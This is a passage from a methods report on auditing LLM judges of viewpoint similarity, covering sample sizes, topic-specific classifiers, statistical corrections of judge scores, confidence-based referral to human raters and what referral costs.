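The judge did 14 points worse on unfamiliar topics. People also did 4 points worse on them, even though they knew the disputes, so those pairs were probably somewhat harder to read, which may explain part of the judge's drop. Subtracting people's drop from the judge's leaves 10 points.

Scoring the same-opinion and opposed pairs separately helps to explain the drop in accuracy. Suppose that on unfamiliar topics the judge got 93% of the same-opinion pairs right but only 55% of the opposed pairs, for an average of 74%. It would then have answered "same" for 69% of all pairs, although only 50% were same-opinion pairs. We would expect this if the judge fell back on the shared subject when it couldn't interpret the opinions. If adding explanations of the terms raised its accuracy to close to 84%, missing facts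 probably caused most of the excess drop.

The number of pairs needed depends on the comparison. To detect a difference d between two groups at 5% significance with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

pairs, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares correct. For 85% against 75%, this is 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 250 pairs per group.

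Measuring the excess drop takes more pairs, because it depends on four uncertain percentages. If the judge and the people rate separate pairs, the bracket contains four terms, which add up to 0.508 for the invented numbers. That gives about 400 pairs in each of the four cells, or 1,600 in total. With 100 per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the excess drop would run from about −4 to 24 points, so the result would be compatible with no excess drop. Even with 400, it would run from 3 to 17. Detecting an excess drop of 5 points would take roughly four times as many pairs.

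There are two ways to reduce the number of pairs people must rate. The judge and the people can rate the same pairs, so that a difficult pair affects both results. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 280 pairs of each kind would be enough. Or the researcher can generate many more pairs for the judge, which can rate them at little expense. If the judge rated 2,000 separate pairs of each kind, people would need to rate only about 190 of each.

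All these figures assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if many come from one dispute. A judge that misunderstands a slogan will probably misjudge every pair that uses it. With m pairs per topic and a correlation of r between results on the same topic, the required number of pairs is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. If 400 pairs come from 20 topics and r is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so they provide about as much information as 205 independent pairs. Ten pairs from each of 40 topics would provide as much as about 276. Adding a topic is therefore more useful than writing more pairs about an old one, though someone has to learn enough about each new dispute to write pairs that depend on it.

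## Using human examples and referring doubtful cases to people

If an audit shows that a judge is much less accurate on a new dispute than on familiar ones, a researcher with some human help can ask people to label examples from the new dispute, or to take over the pairs where the judge's confidence is lowest.

The easiest way to use labels is to put a few in the prompt, as Mehta and Goldwasser did in 2023 when they showed GPT-3 which users a person had accepted and rejected. Recent tests on other tasks suggest that this helps only sometimes, and that a hundred or so labels help more when used outside the prompt.

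### A classifier for each topic

To compare search engines, researchers have a person label which documents are relevant to a query. A new search engine will then find documents that nobody has labelled. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of labelling these documents. The first is to prompt an LLM judge. The second is to take monoT5, a small model already trained to rank documents by relevance, and train a separate version for each query on one person's labels.

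One study tested five LLMs, including GPT-4o, with two different prompts. Each prompt came with either no examples or eight labelled documents, four relevant and four irrelevant. The classifiers trained on 64 to 256 labelled documents per query.

| Source of the labels | Krippendorff's alpha with the human labels |
|---|---|
| LLMs, no examples | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| LLMs, eight examples | 0.32 to 0.58 |
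| Classifier, 64 training documents | 0.81 |
| Classifier, 128 training documents | 0.81 |
| Classifier, 192 training documents | 0.83 |
| Classifier, 256 training documents | 0.88 |

The eight examples raised alpha in six of the ten combinations of model and prompt and lowered it in four. For the smallest LLM, Ministral-3, alpha fell from 0.49 to 0.32 with one prompt and rose from 0.33 to 0.47 with the other.

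Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 labels per topic. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, which had at least eight times as many labels as any LLM. The paper also calculates alpha on the complete set of labels, and if this includes the documents that the classifiers trained on, the classifiers' scores are too high. On an older collection, whose documents came from a different source than monoT5's original training data, only 70% to 75% of the documents that the classifiers labelled relevant were relevant.

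Relevance also differs from similarity of viewpoint. An article about the bridge is relevant to a query about the bridge whichever side it takes, so a judge can assess relevance by matching subjects, which would be a mistake when judging similarity of viewpoint. The alpha values therefore don't predict how well either method would compare opinions.

The LLMs did badly because they accepted far more documents than the human assessors did, which Gienapp and colleagues attribute to a more lenient threshold. A similarity judge also needs a threshold for how alike two views must be, and this depends on the person and the project. A classifier trained on one person's labels can learn that person's threshold without anyone having to state it.

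A classifier trained on residents' labels of posts about the bridge might also learn facts that the LLM lacks. For example, it could learn that "Let the river win" usually comes from supporters, without any information about why. The residents should label single posts rather than pairs, because 150 labelled posts can be combined into 11,175 pairs. This works if the opinions fit into a few categories, such as for, against and undecided. It works less well if the researcher wants to separate mild critics from fierce ones, or to separate people who oppose the bridge for different reasons.

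But a classifier that does well on labelled posts may only have learned their wording, like Körner and colleagues' models, which did much worse on new arguments. It could then fail on a slogan the town coins after the labelling ends. A classifier for the bridge dispute would also be unsuitable for the next one. Gienapp and colleagues warn against using theirs on any topic except the one it was trained on.

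### Correcting the judge's scores

Another option is to keep the LLM judge and use human labels to correct its scores. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, call their method for this Bridge. It assumes that a person and an LLM both start from an underlying score for each item, and that the two scores are related by

LLM score = β × human score + γ × features.

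The features are measurable properties that might affect the LLM differently from people, such as the length of a text. β describes how strongly the LLM's score responds to whatever people are responding to, and γ describes how much each feature distorts it. Rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the human score:

human score = (LLM score − γ × features) / β.

For a yes-or-no question, the LLM score is the logarithm of the odds. If the judge gives a 90% probability that two posts share a perspective, the odds are 9 to 1 and the score is about 2.2. Bridge uses a sample of human labels to estimate β, γ and the cutoff above which people tend to say "same".

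Suppose there are no features, β is 2 and the cutoff is 0.5. The score of 2.2 becomes 1.1, which is above the cutoff by 0.6, and that difference corresponds to a probability of about 65%. A judge's probability of 70% becomes 48%, so the verdict changes from "same" to "different". This would correct a judge that finds agreement too often.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on 2,780 answers scored against detailed criteria and 5,000 choices between two chatbot answers. They used between 20 and 320 human labels and no features. Averaged across the judges, Bridge's corrected probabilities were more accurate than the raw ones and closer to how often people gave each rating. Logistic regression, an ordinary statistical correction, also improved on the raw scores, and Bridge clearly beat it only on the first dataset. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, putting up to 80 labelled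 examples in the prompt helped only slightly.

Without features, however, Bridge can't change the order of the pairs. Suppose the judge misreads "Let the river win" and gives two opposed posts a 95% probability of agreement. Any cutoff high enough to label this pair "different" would do the same to every pair the judge scored lower, including many that really agree. A feature recording that only one of the posts uses the slogan could fix this, but a researcher who knows enough to add that feature could explain the slogan in the prompt instead.

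If the researcher needs only the share of pairs that agree, and not a verdict on each, the correction is simpler. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge that recognises 90% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. If half of all pairs really agree, this judge will report agreement in 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of them. Someone who has measured the two rates on labelled pairs can recover the true share:

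(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 50%.

The labels have to come from the new topic. If the judge recognises only 40% of opposed pairs about the bridge, it will report 75% agreement, and correcting that figure with the old rates will not change it.

### Letting the judge refer pairs to people

None of these corrections shows which individual verdicts to distrust. To identify those, researchers usually ask the judge to rate its confidence in each verdict, accept the verdicts rated above some threshold, and have people judge the rest.

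*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was an early test of GPT-4's ability to predict people's preferences. GPT-4 was given a description of a real person and two possible answers to a question, then asked which answer the person would choose and how certain it was, from 1 to 100. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion surveys.

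| | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all cases | 73% | 64% |
| Correct, certainty of 80 or more | about 90% | 80% |
| Correct, lower certainty | 70% | 60% |
| Share of cases with certainty of 80 or more | 12% | 16% |

GPT-4's certainty helped predict whether it was right, but with this threshold people would still have had to judge more than four in five cases. GPT-3.5's certainty did not predict its accuracy on the survey questions, where the model was right 57% of the time when certain and 58% when not. People were about as accurate as GPT-4 on 300 of the survey questions, where the majority of three crowdworkers was right 63% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62%.

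Dong and colleagues also removed everything from the descriptions except the person's religion, and the number of survey questions on which GPT-4 reported high certainty fell from 480 to 10. This is encouraging because it shows that a model's certainty can respond to missing information. But a description containing only someone's religion is obviously incomplete, whereas "Let the river win" reads like an ordinary sentence and gives a judge no sign that anything is missing.

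*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for setting the threshold. People first label a sample of cases, 500 in the paper's experiments. The researcher then starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, as long as a cautious estimate of how often the judge disagrees with people stays within a chosen limit. When the target was 90% agreement on comparisons of summaries, the method met it in 91% of 1,000 trials but left 44% of the comparisons undecided.

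GPT-4 Turbo stated higher confidence in a correct verdict than in a wrong one only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Jung and colleagues therefore had the model imitate five human annotators and used how often the imitations agreed as the measure of confidence, which raised the figure to between 72% and 76%.

The method guarantees agreement only for new cases that resemble the labelled ones, so 500 labels from old disputes provide no guarantee for the bridge. A threshold set on one form of the task also may not suit another. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), such guarantees become unreliable when the judge chooses among more than two candidates, because higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement with people. Someone using the odd-one-out task should therefore set the threshold on that task.

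Disagreement between several LLMs may also indicate which cases are doubtful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, recommends using this disagreement to choose which texts people review. This should find borderline cases, but it will miss an unfamiliar slogan if all the models interpret it literally.

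### Confidence on new material

Models' stated confidence has become more reliable since 2024. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a text was faithful to its source. A prompt that warned the model about overconfidence and had it argue both sides reduced the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence and its accuracy (its calibration error) from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models lost accuracy with the same prompt, but newer ones mostly didn't. The tests used established benchmarks, though, not new topics.

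Good calibration on most tasks doesn't guarantee good calibration on a new one. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability instead of text, on 18 labelling tasks that included stance. On the median task, Jev was right on 82% of the items for which its confidence was at least 0.9. On empathy in support conversations, it was right on only 38% of such items, barely above the 37% expected by chance. A researcher couldn't have detected this from the confidence scores alone. An unusual subject doesn't always cause poor calibration, since Jev's confidence was particularly well calibrated on features of Indian English, which models usually label badly.

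Difficulty may matter more. Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If an unfamiliar dispute makes the pairs harder to judge, we should expect confidence to fall less than accuracy.

Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer questions about events after their training cutoff. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), refusal rates ranged from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model judging similarity has even less reason to refuse, because any two posts contain something to compare.

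Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models to forecast events after their cutoffs. The models were often wrong when at least 90% confident, but the paper's tables give inconsistent error rates, 15% to 32% in one and 30% to 69% in another. Forecasting also differs from judging similarity of viewpoint, because no briefing could have supplied the answers.

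*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests the move to new material most directly. Its judges, mostly small models, gave the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, such as mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. The researchers fitted a correction to the judges' confidence in one area and applied it in another. With Platt scaling, which shifts and stretches the scores much as Bridge does without features, the correction from another area made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases. Fitting it to 16 labels from the new area reduced this to 12%. Temperature scaling, which only stretches the scores, made the probabilities worse in 13% of cases when fitted in another area and 9% when fitted to the 16 labels. Using the simpler correction therefore helped almost as much as adding new labels, and doing both worked best.

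Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new topic without labels from that topic. For example, the posts in two disputes could look the same to the judge and receive the same confidence scores, even though the judge is right 25% of the time in one dispute and 75% in the other. Any correction based only on the posts and scores would be the same for both disputes, so it would be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

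No study appears to have tested whether a model's stated confidence is reliable when it judges viewpoints on topics it demonstrably didn't know. Evidence from other tasks suggests treating that confidence as unproven on each new dispute until people have checked some of the model's judgments.

### What referral costs for 1,000 pairs

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 pairs to judge. In the audit, the model misjudges 12% of pairs on familiar topics and 26% on the new one. People who know the dispute take three minutes per pair and misjudge 10%, whatever the topic. These numbers and the referral rates below are invented.

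On a familiar topic, the judge refers 200 of 1,000 pairs to people. It tends to be less confident when it is wrong, so the referred pairs contain 72 of its 120 errors, and 48 remain among the 800 pairs it decides itself. People spend 10 hours on the referred pairs and make 20 errors. On a new topic, the result depends on whether the judge becomes less confident where it lacks the facts.

| Situation | Pairs judged by people | Judge's errors | People's errors | All errors | Human hours |
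|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic | 200 | 48 | 20 | 68 | 10 |
| New topic, judge unsure where it lacks facts | 500 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 25 |
| New topic, judge confidently wrong | 200 | 200 | 20 | 220 | 10 |
| New topic, judge alone | 0 | 260 | 0 | 260 | 0 |
| People alone | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

If the judge is unsure mainly about the pairs it gets wrong, referring doubtful pairs to people produces slightly fewer errors than using people alone, in half the time. If it is confidently wrong, referral removes only 40 of the 260 errors. The researcher would see the same thing as on the familiar topic, with 200 pairs referred and 800 confident verdicts. Raising the threshold would help little. Referring another 300 pairs would take 15 more hours, and if the judge is wrong on a quarter of those too, 175 errors would remain. That is almost twice as many as would remain after the same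 number of hours if the judge's confidence were informative.

The researcher can find out which situation applies by having people check a random sample of the pairs that the judge kept. Checking 100 pairs takes five hours. Because people also make mistakes, they should disagree with the judge on about 15 of the 100 if it is wrong on 6% of the pairs it keeps, and on about 30 if it is wrong on 25%. That difference is large enough to detect. With only 30 pairs, the expected numbers would be about 4 and 9, which are easy to confuse. The checkers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites research in which people who saw a model's labels tended to defer to them and worked no faster.

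If the check goes badly, the researcher can refer pairs by their content instead of by the judge's confidence. When classifying the topic, the researcher will have listed the important slogans and names and asked the model to explain them. People could then judge every pair containing a term that the model got wrong. Suppose 240 of the 800 kept pairs contain such a term, and these account for 160 of the judge's 200 errors. Referring them adds 12 hours and cuts total errors from 220 to 84. Nobody seems to have tested this rule, and it can't catch a slogan that the researcher didn't know to list. The disagreements from the random check are a good place to look for missing slogans.
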